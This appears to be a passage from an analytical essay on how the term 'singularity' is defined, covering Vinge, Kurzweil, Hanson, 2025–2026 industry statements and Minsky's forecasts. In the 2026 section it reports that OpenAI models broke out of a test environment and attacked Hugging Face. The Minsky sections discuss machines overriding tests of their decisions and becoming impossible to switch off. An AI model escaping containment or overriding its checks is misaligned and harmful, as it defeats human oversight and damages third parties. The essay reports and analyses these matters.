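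Processor speed blurs the boundary between A and B. A human-level program that runs a million times faster than a brain does about 114 years of thinking in an hour. Vinge told the list that sped-up copies of human minds would not become much greater within themselves, but would still look like a form of superhumanity from outside. Someone who forecasts human-level AI and expects computers to keep getting faster is therefore close to making a singularity claim, perhaps without noticing.

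Forecast E narrowly fails, because its machines stall just above the human level and superhuman AI has to be *clearly* better than the best people. D also fails unless biologists or computer interfaces make some people much smarter than anyone alive today. That would be enough because D rules out only smarter machines, and Vinge did not require the superhuman minds to be artificial. Without superhuman minds of any kind, he thought, technology would produce only a glut of riches that people never properly absorbed.

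One objection is that this definition turns every forecast of superhuman AI into a singularity claim. The word "singularity" would then add nothing to "superhuman AI", and if Hanson was right about what most people accept over a billion years, nearly everyone would be making a singularity claim. Vinge's first statement avoids this by including a date. He said that people had long speculated about superhuman minds a million years away, and that the thought became unsettling only when such minds seemed close. But if the definition includes a date, two people who expect exactly the same events could differ over whether there will be a singularity, just because one expects them later.

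Defenders of the view can reply that the arrival of smarter minds is itself the break, however long it takes. Vinge compared it to the rise of humankind. If Hanson is right that progress was slow for most of the past hundred thousand years, then that rise was slow by modern standards. It was still a break for the other large animals, because a smarter species came to decide what happened to them. This supports the idea of a slow singularity, but not Vinge's talk of a day or two.

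The reply depends on the smarter minds taking charge of something that matters to people. Nielsen doubted that they would, and pointed out that humans don't dominate bacteria in any obvious sense. Vinge agreed that people and superhuman minds might live in the same places, and that people might not even recognise their creation as an intelligence. Superhuman minds would then exist while human history went on much as before. Damien Sullivan, another of the thirteen commentators, told the list that superhuman intelligence has existed for a long time, because companies build aircraft and software that no single person fully understands.

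A better version of the definition would therefore require that superhuman minds also take control of events. Vinge assumes this in most of his 1993 essay. B counts under the definition as Vinge stated it, but to count under the better version, it would also have to include what the machines of 2090 do.

### Whether a slow arrival leaves a prediction barrier

The best-known argument for the prediction barrier comes from the Event Horizon school, which holds that anyone who could predict a superhuman mind's decisions would have to be at least as intelligent as that mind. Yampolskiy turns this into a short proof by contradiction. The argument does not mention speed, though the barrier might seem to require it because people have more time to understand a change that takes fifty years.

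The proof rules out only precise and consistent prediction. Someone who predicts nine decisions out of ten, or only the final result, has not matched the machine's intelligence. Yampolskiy accepts this and gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. Its developers did not know which moves it would choose, but they could predict that it would try to win, and it won.

In this limited form, the barrier applies to B as much as to C. Neither a person in 2040 nor people living alongside the machines of 2090 could foresee those machines' particular decisions. Speed matters more if the machines are only weakly superhuman. Such a machine thinks much as a person does, so people could follow its reasoning if they had the time, but they can't keep up because it does a century of work within hours.

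A slow arrival changes how the barrier moves. Michael Lorrey argued on the mailing list that the singularity is really a horizon that recedes as people become more intelligent and that nobody ever reaches. Vinge agreed that someone who became greater than human would see it that way. He still preferred "singularity", because he expected a change as large as the one from chimpanzee to human, and because a person who changed that much might no longer be the same person. He said that a child develops from an embryo, but that it seems wrong to describe this as an embryo moving past its horizon.

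People who stay as they are could also predict further ahead in B than in C. The engineers in B build each generation of machines themselves, so they can study one before they make the next, and by 2085 they would know a great deal about what was coming in 2090. In C the whole sequence takes two years. A slow arrival therefore gives people repeated chances to predict, and perhaps to choose, the general direction, though they still couldn't predict the details. Vinge seems to have agreed. He hoped for a soft takeoff because it would be much safer, and he told Hanson that if one came, speculating about what superhuman minds would be like would be "a matter of life and death".

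## The view that accelerating change is enough

A third view counts a forecast as a singularity claim if it predicts technological change fast enough to transform human life, even without an intelligence explosion or smarter-than-human minds. Ulam's 1958 report of a conversation about ever faster progress fits this view, but the detailed versions come from Ray Kurzweil and Robin Hanson. Kurzweil expects one smooth acceleration, while Hanson expects a sudden jump in the growth rate of the world economy.

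### Kurzweil's two dates

*Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes Kurzweil's prediction that by 2029 an AI will "do everything that any human being can do". By 2045, he says, people will multiply their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with the AI they have created. He applies the term "singularity" to this merger, not to the arrival of human-level AI sixteen years earlier.

His 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* gives the same dates but makes a more modest prediction for 2029, that a computer will pass the Turing test. In this test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

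Kurzweil explained the gap partly by the difference between passing for an ordinary person and being good at AI research. In October 2003 he remarked that a hundred people from a shopping mall could pass a Turing test and still be poor at improving intelligence. In the book, he adds that they would probably have trouble building even a simple computer, and that faster brains would not immediately help them. A hundred scientists and engineers would do better, and a machine equal to a million of them, each working at high speed, would eventually make intelligence grow very quickly. Kurzweil thought a computer that had only just passed the test would be more like the shoppers and would still need years to acquire the right skills and knowledge.

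The shopping-mall argument is a good reason to doubt an explosion on the day a machine passes the test, but it only weakly supports a gap as long as sixteen years. It also fits badly with Kurzweil's bolder description of 2029, in which a machine can do everything *any* human being can do. Some human beings are excellent AI researchers, so such a machine would already be one too. The argument works only if the machine of 2029 has the abilities of an average person.

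The rest of his case for 2045 is about the amount of computing power. He estimated that a human brain performs about 10^16 calculations per second, and that a thousand dollars would buy that much computing by around 2020. By the early 2030s, the world's machines would have as much capacity as all living human brains. He did not count this as the singularity, because it would not yet have greatly expanded human intelligence. By 2045, he expected the new machine intelligence to be about a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence in 2005.

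If machines match humanity's total capacity in 2032 and reach a billion times that capacity in 2045, they have to double it about thirty times in thirteen years, or about once every five months. This is much faster than the two years usually given for Moore's law. Kurzweil allows for that because he thinks the growth rate itself rises as successful technologies attract more money. He also accepts that each technology starts slowly, grows quickly and levels off, as vacuum tubes did before transistors replaced them. The overall curve therefore stays smooth only if a replacement is always ready in time.

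Kurzweil chose 2045 as the year in which the total becomes overwhelming, so he can be right without any particular event happening that year. His test also counts people as part of the new intelligence. He expects most people to gradually add machine intelligence to their own brains, whereas in Good's argument the machines far surpass human intelligence.

Kurzweil does expect machines to improve themselves. He writes that machines able to do engineering will have access to their own designs and be able to change them, and he accepts the logic of runaway AI while disputing its timing. Whether his forecast includes an intelligence explosion depends on whether sixteen years is a "short time". But he bases his general theory on a much older kind of feedback, in which the products of one stage of evolution or technology help to create the next, and he applies it to biological evolution long before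 there were machines. He calls 2045 the singularity because of the size of the change, and he would have the same reason if people had done all the engineering.

### Hanson's growth eras

Hanson at first doubted that any one invention could bring a singularity, by which he meant a period of extremely rapid economic growth. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), he argued that such an invention would have to improve almost every kind of investment in the world, including the worst project that anyone still thought worth funding. Most inventions improve one input and leave the others as bottlenecks. Hanson pointed out, for example, that free electricity generation would save consumers little in the short term, because they pay mostly for transporting the electricity. He thought that all new technologies together might bring fast growth in about 150 years.

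A few months later he looked at the question historically. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, took estimates of world output over two million years, most of them by the economic historian Brad DeLong, and tried to describe them with very few growth rates. DeLong had worked out early output from population, since income per person had changed little for most of history. Hanson found that three eras of steady exponential growth, with transitions between them, fitted the series well. He also presented the result in a mailing-list post with the title *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*

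Ten years later he set out the theory for general readers in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, which gives these figures:

| Era | Doubling time | Speed compared with the era before |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | about 250,000 years | |
| Farming | about 900 years | about 250 times as fast |
| Industry | about 15 years | about 60 times as fast |
| Next era (projected) | a week to a month | 60 to 250 times as fast |

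The foraging and farming figures measure population, and the industrial figure measures economic output. Hanson calls each change of era a singularity, so by his account the world has already had at least two.

A faster era can take over suddenly even if its own growth rate stays constant. Hanson suggests imagining a new sector that grows at its own rate inside the old economy and is at first too small to affect the total. If the sector makes up 1% of the economy and doubles every month while the rest barely grows, it will make up half of the economy within seven months. Total growth then speeds up to match the new sector's.

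The projected figure does not quite follow from the others. Fifteen years divided by 60 is three months, and divided by 250 is about three weeks, so the table implies a doubling time of three weeks to three months. The shorter estimate is closer to the version Hanson preferred in his 1998 paper, in which the industrial transition is still going on and industry's underlying doubling time is only 6.3 years. If growth speeds up as much as it did in earlier transitions, that version gives a next doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. An alternative version, which fits the data almost as well, gives a range of about 18 days to four years. Growth would be much faster than today's in either version, but doubling every four years would be far less strange than doubling every two weeks.

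Hanson's estimates of when the next era might begin are even less certain. Output doubled about nine times in the foraging era and seven in the farming era, and by 2008 it had doubled about ten times in the industrial era. If every era lasts for a similar number of doublings, the next is already overdue. If the industrial era lasts for sixteen doublings, the number of times animal brains doubled in size before humans appeared, the next era would begin by around 2075.

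Two earlier transitions are very little evidence for a third, and the data on them are poor. Hanson admits in *Testing My Growth Model*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that the data for the foraging and early farming eras are weak. A contributor to the online discussion *Does economic history point toward a singularity* who had modelled the same history thought the data so bad that elaborate mathematics might give no more insight than verbal argument. In the December 2000 version of *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new era within a century. He complained on his blog that the opening of the 2008 article was bolder than his last draft, which had said that a new discontinuity *may* come.

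Recent growth doesn't show an acceleration either. Hanson found that the world economy grew fairly steadily from 1950 to 2003 and that no single technology, including computers, visibly affected the figures. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that the long history of growth supports his general idea that a radical speed-up is possible, but also that growth over the last half-century has fallen well behind the long-term trend. This counts against the view that the economy has been accelerating all along, but not against Hanson's theory, which predicts steady growth between transitions.

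### Growth without smarter machines

By 2008 Hanson had suggested that a machine able to replace human workers in general might be a broad enough invention to start the next era. In rich countries about two-thirds of all income goes directly to wages, and much of the rest pays for labour indirectly. Even a spectacular improvement in farming, mining, energy or construction would make little difference, because each is only a small part of the economy. A machine that could replace workers in general would affect all of them at once.

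The machine would not have to be cleverer than the people it replaced. Hanson thought the most likely candidates were copies of scanned human brains, as in the model that Yudkowsky called a speed-up. The first machine might cost many billions of dollars to develop, but the first copy might cost millions and the millionth only thousands. If a copy costs $5,000 and does work worth $50,000 a year, it earns enough to buy another copy in about five weeks, ignoring running costs. If its owners spend all the income on more copies, the number of copies can double every five weeks until wages fall or the owners run out of something such as electricity or factory space. A human population cannot grow this fast, because each new worker takes about two decades to raise and educate.

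Hanson gives two further reasons for fast growth. The cost of computing has long fallen much faster than the economy has grown, so if most workers were computers, the cost of a worker would fall just as fast. People also improve a technology faster when more of them use and study it, and computers would be used and studied a great deal in an economy that ran on them.

Machines have been replacing workers for centuries without causing such growth. Hanson argues that this is because they have so far taken over only some tasks, which often made the remaining human tasks more valuable. Mass production of cars, for example, raised the wages of machinists and designers, though it hurt saddle makers. He compares human tasks to land and machine tasks to a rising sea. If many jobs need about the same level of ability, they form a wide plateau, and once the water reaches the edge, a small further rise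 floods all of it.

His forecast depends on this step. If machines still cannot do some essential tasks, those tasks become the bottlenecks he described in 1998. Hanson expects brain copies to become capable of most tasks at about the same time because their relative abilities should be close to a person's. That is less obviously true of AI systems with more uneven abilities, such as a program that is superb at mathematics but poor at managing a building site.

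The forecast contains a self-improvement loop, because some of the machine workers would presumably design computers. The loop makes machines cheaper, faster and more numerous, but it need not make them smarter. Hanson writes that his forecast does not depend on how quickly people first achieve machine intelligence or how quickly that intelligence increases. Machines that do most important mental tasks as well as people would be enough for it.

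### How people used the word in 2025 and 2026

The gradual version of the singularity became much more prominent in June 2025, when Sam Altman published the essay *The Gentle Singularity*. He wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." In Vinge's sense, nobody should be able to describe what lies beyond an event horizon. Altman seems to mean a point of no return, because he predicted systems that produce new insights in 2026 and robots that do real-world tasks in 2027. He also expected people in the 2030s to love their families and swim in lakes much as they do now.

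Altman described a self-improvement loop. Researchers were already using AI to build better AI, which he called "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" and distinguished from an AI that updates its own code without help. He said progress would be very different if AI allowed people to do a decade of research in a year. He also believed that superintelligence was close. But he thought the singularity had already begun, although neither the full loop nor superintelligence existed yet, and that it would happen "bit by bit".

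Altman made the claim more directly on the *Relentless* podcast on 25 July 2026: "We are now, like, in the singularity." He again described the transition as part of one continuous exponential. Journalists then explained the word in different ways. Zahn (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, took it to mean that AI can improve itself. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, took it to mean that AI surpasses humans, and contrasted Altman's gradual change with the unmistakable break that Kurzweil expects.

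The sceptics also used their own definitions. Brian Jackson, a technology analyst, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the singularity would require an AI that sets its own goals and can sustain itself. He said OpenAI's models had not met this standard when they broke out of a test environment a few days earlier and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, because they were still pursuing a task that people had given them. The University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) argues that we are not, because AI cannot yet learn as it goes or make itself smarter. Both objections may well be right about the machines of July 2026, but neither refutes the claim that a long period of exponential change has reached an important stage.

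Other leaders of the industry used the word too. Elon Musk had been saying since January 2026 that the singularity had arrived, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), and in July he wrote on X, "We are in the Singularity." Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, said more cautiously on a Stanford University podcast that humanity was standing in the "foothills of the singularity", which suggests that most of the change is still ahead. In August Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, dated the world's entry into the singularity to 1 January 2026. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also expects AI to advance very quickly, but Axios reports that he prefers to call it "the AI exponential".

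The most informative case is Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In May 2026, he put the chance at 60% or more that an AI system could build its own successor with no human involvement by the end of 2028 (Clark, 2026, *Automating AI Research*). In September, he and others, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote a paper that reportedly says no intelligence explosion has yet occurred. In October, he told the International Monetary Fund that the singularity had begun in 2026.

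If the report of the paper is accurate, Clark used "singularity" for something that can begin before an intelligence explosion. He may have meant only that the first stage of a future explosion had begun, so his remarks don't prove he holds the accelerating-change view. But they show that by 2026 a well-informed speaker could say "the singularity has begun" and "there has been no intelligence explosion" within weeks of each other.

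Other evidence from these months is consistent with the paper's factual claims. Axios reported in August that people still chose the research goals, checked the results and ran the computing infrastructure. According to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026), Pachocki wrote in early September that AI models would soon be able to improve themselves without human intervention, so he did not think they could yet.

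Hanson's definition gives the clearest test of whether the singularity has begun. He calculated that if the transition were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, the world economy would be doubling every year within three years of the first unusual growth, and might grow a millionfold in the two years after that. None of these speakers claimed that the economy was already growing anything like that fast. Faster research at a few companies could precede such growth, but it could also run into the bottlenecks Hanson described.

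### Which forecasts count

Forecast D, in which technology speeds up until people cannot follow it, is a singularity claim on this view but not under the other two definitions. Hanson's forecast is close to D but adds human-level machines. He would want D's forecaster to say whether the economy shifts to a faster growth rate, since people might lose track of technology simply because it becomes more complicated.

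Forecast B may count as a singularity claim, depending on what "steady work by human engineers" means. If each decade brings roughly as much change as the last, nothing accelerates and B does not count. If progress is exponential, B resembles Kurzweil's forecast, except that its gap is fifty years instead of sixteen, and it counts if the total change is large enough to transform human life. For Hanson, it counts only if economic growth jumps at some point.

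Forecast C, with its two-year explosion, almost certainly meets Hanson's definition, unless the explosion stays inside the laboratories while companies and governments slowly work out how to use the results. Axios considers such a delay possible. With that delay, C would meet the strict definition years before it met Hanson's.

Forecasts A and E do not count as they stand, because neither includes a claim about the pace of change in society. But both come much closer than they do on the strict definition, because both include machines of at least human level. If those machines are cheap to copy, Hanson's argument applies to them, and the stalled self-improvement in E hardly matters. Someone who publishes A and accepts Hanson's economics should therefore expect a singularity.

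### Whether steady exponential growth has a special point

The main objection to this view is that a steady exponential looks the same from every point on it. A quantity that doubles every two years grows 32-fold in ten years, whether the ten years start in 1900 or in 2026. Altman says the curve of technological progress always looks "vertical looking forward and flat going backwards". He is right, but it would have looked the same in 1900, so this cannot be the reason that 2026 is "the moment".

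Where an exponential curve appears to bend depends on where the graph ends. On a graph with a linear scale, a quantity that doubles every two years is at one-eighth of its final height six years before the right-hand edge. The same quantity therefore seems to take off around 2014 if the graph ends in 2020, and around 2034 if it ends in 2040.

Kurzweil can reply that a date is special if machine capacity crosses a fixed level then. Machine capacity grows while the capacity of human brains stays nearly constant, so machines overtake humans in a definite year, however smooth the growth. This is a good answer, but on his own figures the crossing comes in the early 2030s, and he puts the singularity more than a decade later, when machine capacity reaches a billion times the human total. A threshold of a thousand times would be just as defensible and, at five months per doubling, would move the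 singularity from 2045 to about 2036. The threshold is therefore arbitrary, although the two dates are only about nine years apart because the growth is so fast.

A defender of this view can also deny that the growth is a plain exponential. If the doubling time keeps shrinking, the growth rate differs from year to year, and there is, for example, a first year in which capacity doubles within a month. But such a curve still has no single point at which the singularity must begin, unless someone explains why one doubling time matters more than another.

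Hanson agrees that no year within an era of steady growth is special. He avoids the objection by using "singularity" only for the change from one growth rate to a much higher one, which a historian with good data could find without choosing a threshold. His picture of the flooded plateau also explains how smooth progress in machines can have a sudden effect on the economy. However, this defence does not help Altman, because Hanson would call "one smooth curve" with a constant growth rate an ordinary era.

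Another reply is based on human limits. Even if the percentage growth never changes, people read, learn and retrain at roughly constant speeds, so at some point a single year brings more change than they can absorb. That gives forecast D a special point, though probably a different one for each person and institution. It also fits the definition in Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, where a computer scientist who doubts that there will be a singularity describes it as a moment when change is so rapid that people have no hope of understanding its implications. Altman cannot easily use this reply, because he expects people to adapt to almost anything and thinks living through the singularity will probably feel "impressive but manageable".

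## What Minsky forecast, and whether machines improve themselves in it

Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). His most famous forecast appeared in *Life* magazine on 20 November 1970, in an article by the journalist Brad Darrach about Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that "in from three to eight years" there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being. People often end the quotation there. The shortened version predicts human-level AI between 1973 and 1978 and nothing about what happens next, so it is forecast A with a much earlier date.

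In the full quotation in Darrach's *Shaky, the first electronic person*, the machine would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. It would then "begin to educate itself with fantastic speed", reach genius level in a few months, and have "incalculable" powers a few months after that. The short quotation leaves out the self-education and its results, which are the only parts that could make the forecast a singularity claim. With them, the forecast resembles C but is faster, because C allows the machines two years to become far superhuman.

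The passage makes more sense if the machine gets better at learning as it educates itself, because reading alone would hardly take an average mind past genius level within about a year. But self-education doesn't require this. A student who reads every book in a library learns a great deal without necessarily becoming a faster learner, and a machine that did only this would have no self-improvement loop.

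Later in the article, Darrach describes a loop in which machines design machines. He attributes the idea to "the men at Project MAC", the MIT computing laboratory where Minsky worked. They reasoned that soon after a computer could program a computer, another would be able to design and build one vastly more intelligent than itself, "and so on indefinitely". This is close to Good's argument. Minsky commented, "I'm afraid the spiral could get out of control." Darrach credits the reasoning to the group and only the comment to Minsky, but Minsky's worry implies that he did not reject the reasoning.

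The Project MAC passage contains little about speed, since "in fairly short order" applies only to the first step. The remark about self-education gives a speed but doesn't mention design. Together, the two passages describe an intelligence explosion.

Programs that write programs need not lead to a singularity. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg, working with the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum at Stanford, told Darrach that computers would before long write such programs. Lederberg wanted this because programming a computer for each new chemistry problem was tedious. A program that writes other programs saves labour, but the programs it writes need not be any better at programming than it is.

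### Losing control

Darrach reports two ways people might lose control of computers. The spiral would produce machines too complex for anyone to monitor. People might also become too dependent on computers to switch them off, even if the machines were not superhuman. Minsky said that switching off a system that defended a country or ran its economy would be like cutting off the country's food supply. He added that the Russians were only about three years behind in AI and would have the United States at their mercy if it switched its system off.

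Minsky said that if computers got control, people might never get it back, and "if we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Programmers might make a computer test its important decisions for their value to human beings, but an autonomous computer could presumably write a program that overrode the test, even without malice. Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert therefore thought that people had to solve the problem of control before they put computers in charge of anything essential.

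Darrach checked the forecast with other AI researchers. Many thought Minsky's timetable somewhat wishful, and a common remark was "give us 15 years", which would have meant about 1985. They agreed that such a machine would come and that it could "roll up centuries of growth in science, education and the arts", which is a claim about accelerating change. Darrach doesn't quote any of them on whether the machine would go from average to genius in a few months.

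### Whether Minsky said it

Minsky denied the quotation, and Muehlhauser traced the denial through three later books. The historian Pamela McCorduck wrote that Minsky was upset enough to write "a long rebuttal and denial of quotations attributed to him". Another historian, Daniel Crevier, wrote that Minsky vehemently denied the three-to-eight-year sentence and issued a letter denouncing the article. In an interview published in 1997, Minsky said the quotation was "made up".

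Muehlhauser did not find the rebuttal, and he lists as an open question whether anyone still has a copy. Without it, it is unclear which remarks Minsky denied. Crevier mentions only the sentence with the date. McCorduck's plural "quotations" might also cover the remarks about the months of self-education, the spiral and the pets.

There are good reasons to distrust Darrach. He calls Alan Turing "Ronald Turing", misspells the robot's name throughout and claims that it could explore the moon for months without instructions from Earth. According to Crevier, it could barely negotiate straight corridors. Darrach opens with an eyewitness account of the robot searching several rooms, moving a ramp into place and pushing a block off a platform. But Bert Raphael, one of the heads of the Shakey project, said that the laboratory was changing computer systems during Darrach's whole visit and never demonstrated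 anything for him. Raphael also said that many of the direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. His complaint is more serious than the factual errors because, if he was right, Darrach invented a scene and could have invented quotations too.

Raphael and Minsky both had reason to disown an embarrassing article, and Minsky's memory is not conclusive evidence. In 1997 he recalled that in those days he had agreed with John McCarthy, another founder of the field, that an intelligent system would take "from four to four hundred years". Muehlhauser found no source earlier than 1981 in which Minsky endorses this range, and none earlier than 1977 in which McCarthy gives a similar one. By then the field had become much less optimistic, so Minsky may have been attributing a later view to his younger self.

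It is also possible that Minsky didn't mean what he said. In *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me “Racist”*, Horgan recalls that before he interviewed Minsky in 1993, a former associate begged him not to exploit Minsky's "penchant for outrageous utterances". The associate wanted Horgan to ask Minsky whether he meant any such remark, and to use it only if Minsky said it three times. The comment was anonymous and came more than twenty years after the *Life* article, so it shows only that the possibility is real.

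The article itself contains some evidence against the date. Darrach reports that in the autumn of 1970 Minsky and Papert began a two-year "crash attack" on machine learning, trying to teach a computer to understand nursery rhymes. Papert said it took a page of instructions to tell the machine that when Mary had a little lamb, she didn't have it for lunch. Only an extremely optimistic researcher at that stage would have expected a machine that could read Shakespeare by 1973.

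Later sources have also misquoted Minsky. In Muehlhauser's transcription, the machine "will be able to" educate itself, where *Life* has "will begin to". The change turns a prediction into a statement about ability. American Heritage (2001) quotes Minsky as saying, "Within 10 years computers won't even keep us as pets", and connects the remark with 1967. This looks like a garbled version of the sentence in *Life*, which gives no date and includes the words "if we're lucky".

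On this evidence, it is doubtful that Minsky seriously forecast human-level AI by 1978. It is easier to believe that he said the rest of the quotation, because he had already published something similar.

### The 1966 article

Self-improvement was one of the goals of AI research from the beginning. Mitchell notes in *Symbols versus Cybernetics* that the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth summer meeting, which launched the field, included an attempt to find out how to make machines "improve themselves". Minsky was one of the organisers. This research aim does not show that the organisers expected an intelligence explosion.

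Ten years later, Minsky wrote about the consequences of reaching that aim in an article on artificial intelligence for the September 1966 issue of *Scientific American*. The magazine printed an extract fifty years later as *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966*. In the extract, Minsky writes that to improve itself substantially, a program needs at least a rudimentary understanding of how it solves problems and some ability to recognise an improvement when it finds one. If it had a model of its own workings, it could treat self-improvement as one more problem to solve.

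This is a full self-improvement loop, because the program uses its problem-solving ability to raise that same ability. It could start with less ability than Good's loop, which begins with a machine that far surpasses every human being. Minsky's program needs only enough ability to understand itself, which in principle it could have before it matched people at most other things.

Minsky thought the programs of 1966 were "not quite smart enough", because they could improve only programs much simpler than themselves. Once people devised programs with a genuine capacity for self-improvement, he wrote, "a rapid evolutionary process will begin". He doubted whether people could keep control of the machines, "assuming that we would want to". He expected the presence of "intellectually superior beings" to change human activities and aspirations utterly.

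The 1966 extract omits some text before the sentence about control. Arthur C. Clarke quoted much of the missing text in *The Mind of the Machine* (*Playboy*, 1968). In that passage, Minsky says that as the machine improves, people will begin to see everything they associate with consciousness, intuition and intelligence. Minsky originally wrote that the machine improves both itself and its model of itself, but Clarke left those words out, so *Playboy* readers could have thought Minsky meant ordinary improvement by engineers. Minsky calls the point when people begin to see these qualities a threshold. He finds it hard to judge how near it is, but he expects that afterwards "the world will not be the same".

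Minsky also says it is unreasonable to think machines could become nearly as intelligent as people "and then stop", or that people will always be able to compete with them. Chalmers later made a longer version of this argument, saying that a ceiling at exactly the human level would be quite a coincidence. The argument makes forecast E, in which the loop stalls just above the human level, look unlikely, though it does not exclude a stall somewhat higher up.

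Like Good, Minsky gives no reason to think that the gains will be large or quick. "Rapid" is also vague next to "evolutionary", since a process could run thousands of times faster than natural selection and still take decades. The article could therefore be read as forecasting a slow takeoff, although its sentences about a threshold and a world that would not be the same suggest that Minsky had something much faster in mind.

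Clarke was less vague. Just after quoting Minsky, he predicted "a mental explosion" within a few generations of computers, each of which might by then last only a few months, and then he turned to Good. The explosion and the timescale of months are Clarke's, so they aren't evidence of what Minsky believed, but they show how one well-informed reader of the time developed the idea. The timescale was also in print two years before the *Life* article, so Darrach could have put together something like the disputed quotation without Minsky's help.

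### Forecasts without a loop

Minsky also made forecasts in the 1960s without mentioning self-improvement. In 1961, at 33, he said that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within his and his colleagues' lifetimes. Muehlhauser, who quotes the remark, notes that Minsky died in 2016. The forecast is tentative, and Minsky didn't say what would make machines more intelligent than people.

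In a panel discussion published around the same time, Minsky said that an IBM 704 with a larger memory could still possibly be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas, though he doubted it. The 704 was a 1950s computer, and Muehlhauser cites a comparison in which a 2015 smartphone is 2.9 million times as fast. If a machine that slow might have been enough, the main obstacle was the program. A program that only had to rewrite itself could improve faster, because it would not have to wait for better hardware.

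The best known of these forecasts is from a 1967 book, in which Minsky wrote that "within a generation" few "compartments of intellect" would remain outside the machine's realm, and the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". A generation is usually 25 to 30 years, which puts the date in the 1990s. The machine would be at or just below human level, since a few kinds of thinking would still be beyond it. The passage doesn't mention a self-improvement loop, a superhuman machine or a loss of control, so it is close to forecast A.

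In the 1967 passage, Minsky did not say what would follow human-level AI, but only a year earlier he had published the article about self-improving programs and intellectually superior beings. A forecaster's silence on what comes next is weak evidence that they expected only a useful new technology, at least when the forecast is a sentence or two in a book about something else.

The 1967 date casts further doubt on the one in *Life*. Within three years, Minsky would have had to shorten his estimate from about a generation to between three and eight years, while he was still struggling with nursery rhymes.

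### The more cautious essay of 1982

In *Why People Think Computers Can't*, Minsky (1982) returned to machines that improve themselves. He was mainly answering people who thought computers would never really think. He argued that machines could in principle be more self-aware than people, because programmers could give them ways to examine their own mechanisms as they worked. Once machines were smart enough to make sense of what they found, he saw no special problem in giving them the insight to "understand, change, and improve themselves", though he added that this "might not be so wise to do".

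He also gave a reason people might do it anyway. A robot with an important long-term task has to know what it can do, or it will start projects it can't finish. To solve new kinds of problems, it may need to understand how it solves easier ones. Any really robust problem solver may therefore have to understand itself well enough to change itself. Minsky asked why such machines, if they kept changing themselves for long enough, shouldn't reach "for richer mental lives than people have".

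In 1982 Minsky still described machines improving themselves, but he dropped the word "rapid", and "long enough" suggests that he expected the process to take time. He thought it would be "a long time" before anyone learned enough about common sense to make machines as smart as people. He was also glad to leave future generations to choose whether to build machines better than ourselves, whereas in 1966 he had the evolutionary process beginning once people had devised the right programs.

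Common sense was the main reason for the delay. In 1961 James Slagle wrote a program that could do college calculus with only about a hundred facts, but it took until around 1970 to build robot programs that could stack children's blocks. Minsky concluded that much expert thinking is simpler than a child's ordinary play. He also thought a program would need common sense to understand how even a simple problem-solving program works. Self-improvement depends on this ability, which by his own account had hardly advanced in sixteen years. In 1966 he said that programs could improve only programs much simpler than themselves, and in 1982 he said that some simple programs could understand a little about how some simpler ones work.

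The essay also contains Minsky's clearest description of how such a loop speeds up, but it is about children. A child who starts to think about how to learn better might set off "exponential learning growth", because each better way of learning leads to others. Minsky suggested that this could explain genius without any special gift. The idea resembles the disputed passage in *Life*, where a machine of average intelligence educates itself and becomes a genius. That resemblance makes the passage a little more believable as something Minsky might have said. But the comparison with people also counts against an explosion, because in people the process ends with an Einstein, and Minsky does not say in 1982 that it would go much further in machines. He does say that evolution must have constrained the wiring of the brain, whereas people can wire machines however they wish.

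Near the end, Minsky describes a loop between people and machines, in which new ideas about thinking lead to new machines and the machines lead to further ideas. He writes, "No one can tell where that will lead". This claim about the limits of foresight differs from Vinge's prediction barrier because the uncertainty does not come from minds smarter than ours.

### Much faster minds in 1994

In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, another article in *Scientific American* (October 1994), Minsky argues that people have reached a plateau. He sees no sign that we are getting smarter, and he cites a review of memory experiments in which nobody learned more than about two bits per second for long. At that rate, someone studying twelve hours a day for a hundred years would learn about three billion bits, less than a compact disc holds. He thinks longer lives would help, but that people would eventually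 have to extend their brains and then replace them completely.

The replacements would come from nanotechnology, the construction of machines atom by atom. Since events in computer chips already happened millions of times faster than those in brain cells, Minsky believed people could design "mind-children", a term he borrowed from Moravec, that would think a million times faster than we do. To such a mind, half a minute might seem as long as a year, and an hour as long as a human lifetime.

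These minds are superhuman, but machines that improve machines have no clear part in creating them. The closest Minsky comes to a self-improvement loop is an assembly machine that copies itself. He says that if each copy took a week, there would be a billion machines in less than a year, which is correct, since thirty doublings are enough. But the copies are no better than the original, so only the number of machines grows, as with the brain copies in Hanson's economy. The one-week doubling time happens to match the fast end of Hanson's projection for the next era of growth. People with improved brains would presumably be better at improving brains, which would complete a self-improvement loop, but Minsky does not draw that conclusion.

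Minsky gives no date for the faster minds, though he expects the necessary construction machines "in the decades to come". The fear of losing control has mostly gone too. He warns people to take care with anything that can reproduce itself and wonders who should decide what the mind-children are like. But he says robots will inherit the earth, "but they will be our children", and he sees little sense in thinking in terms of "us" and "them", because people will be turning themselves into machines.

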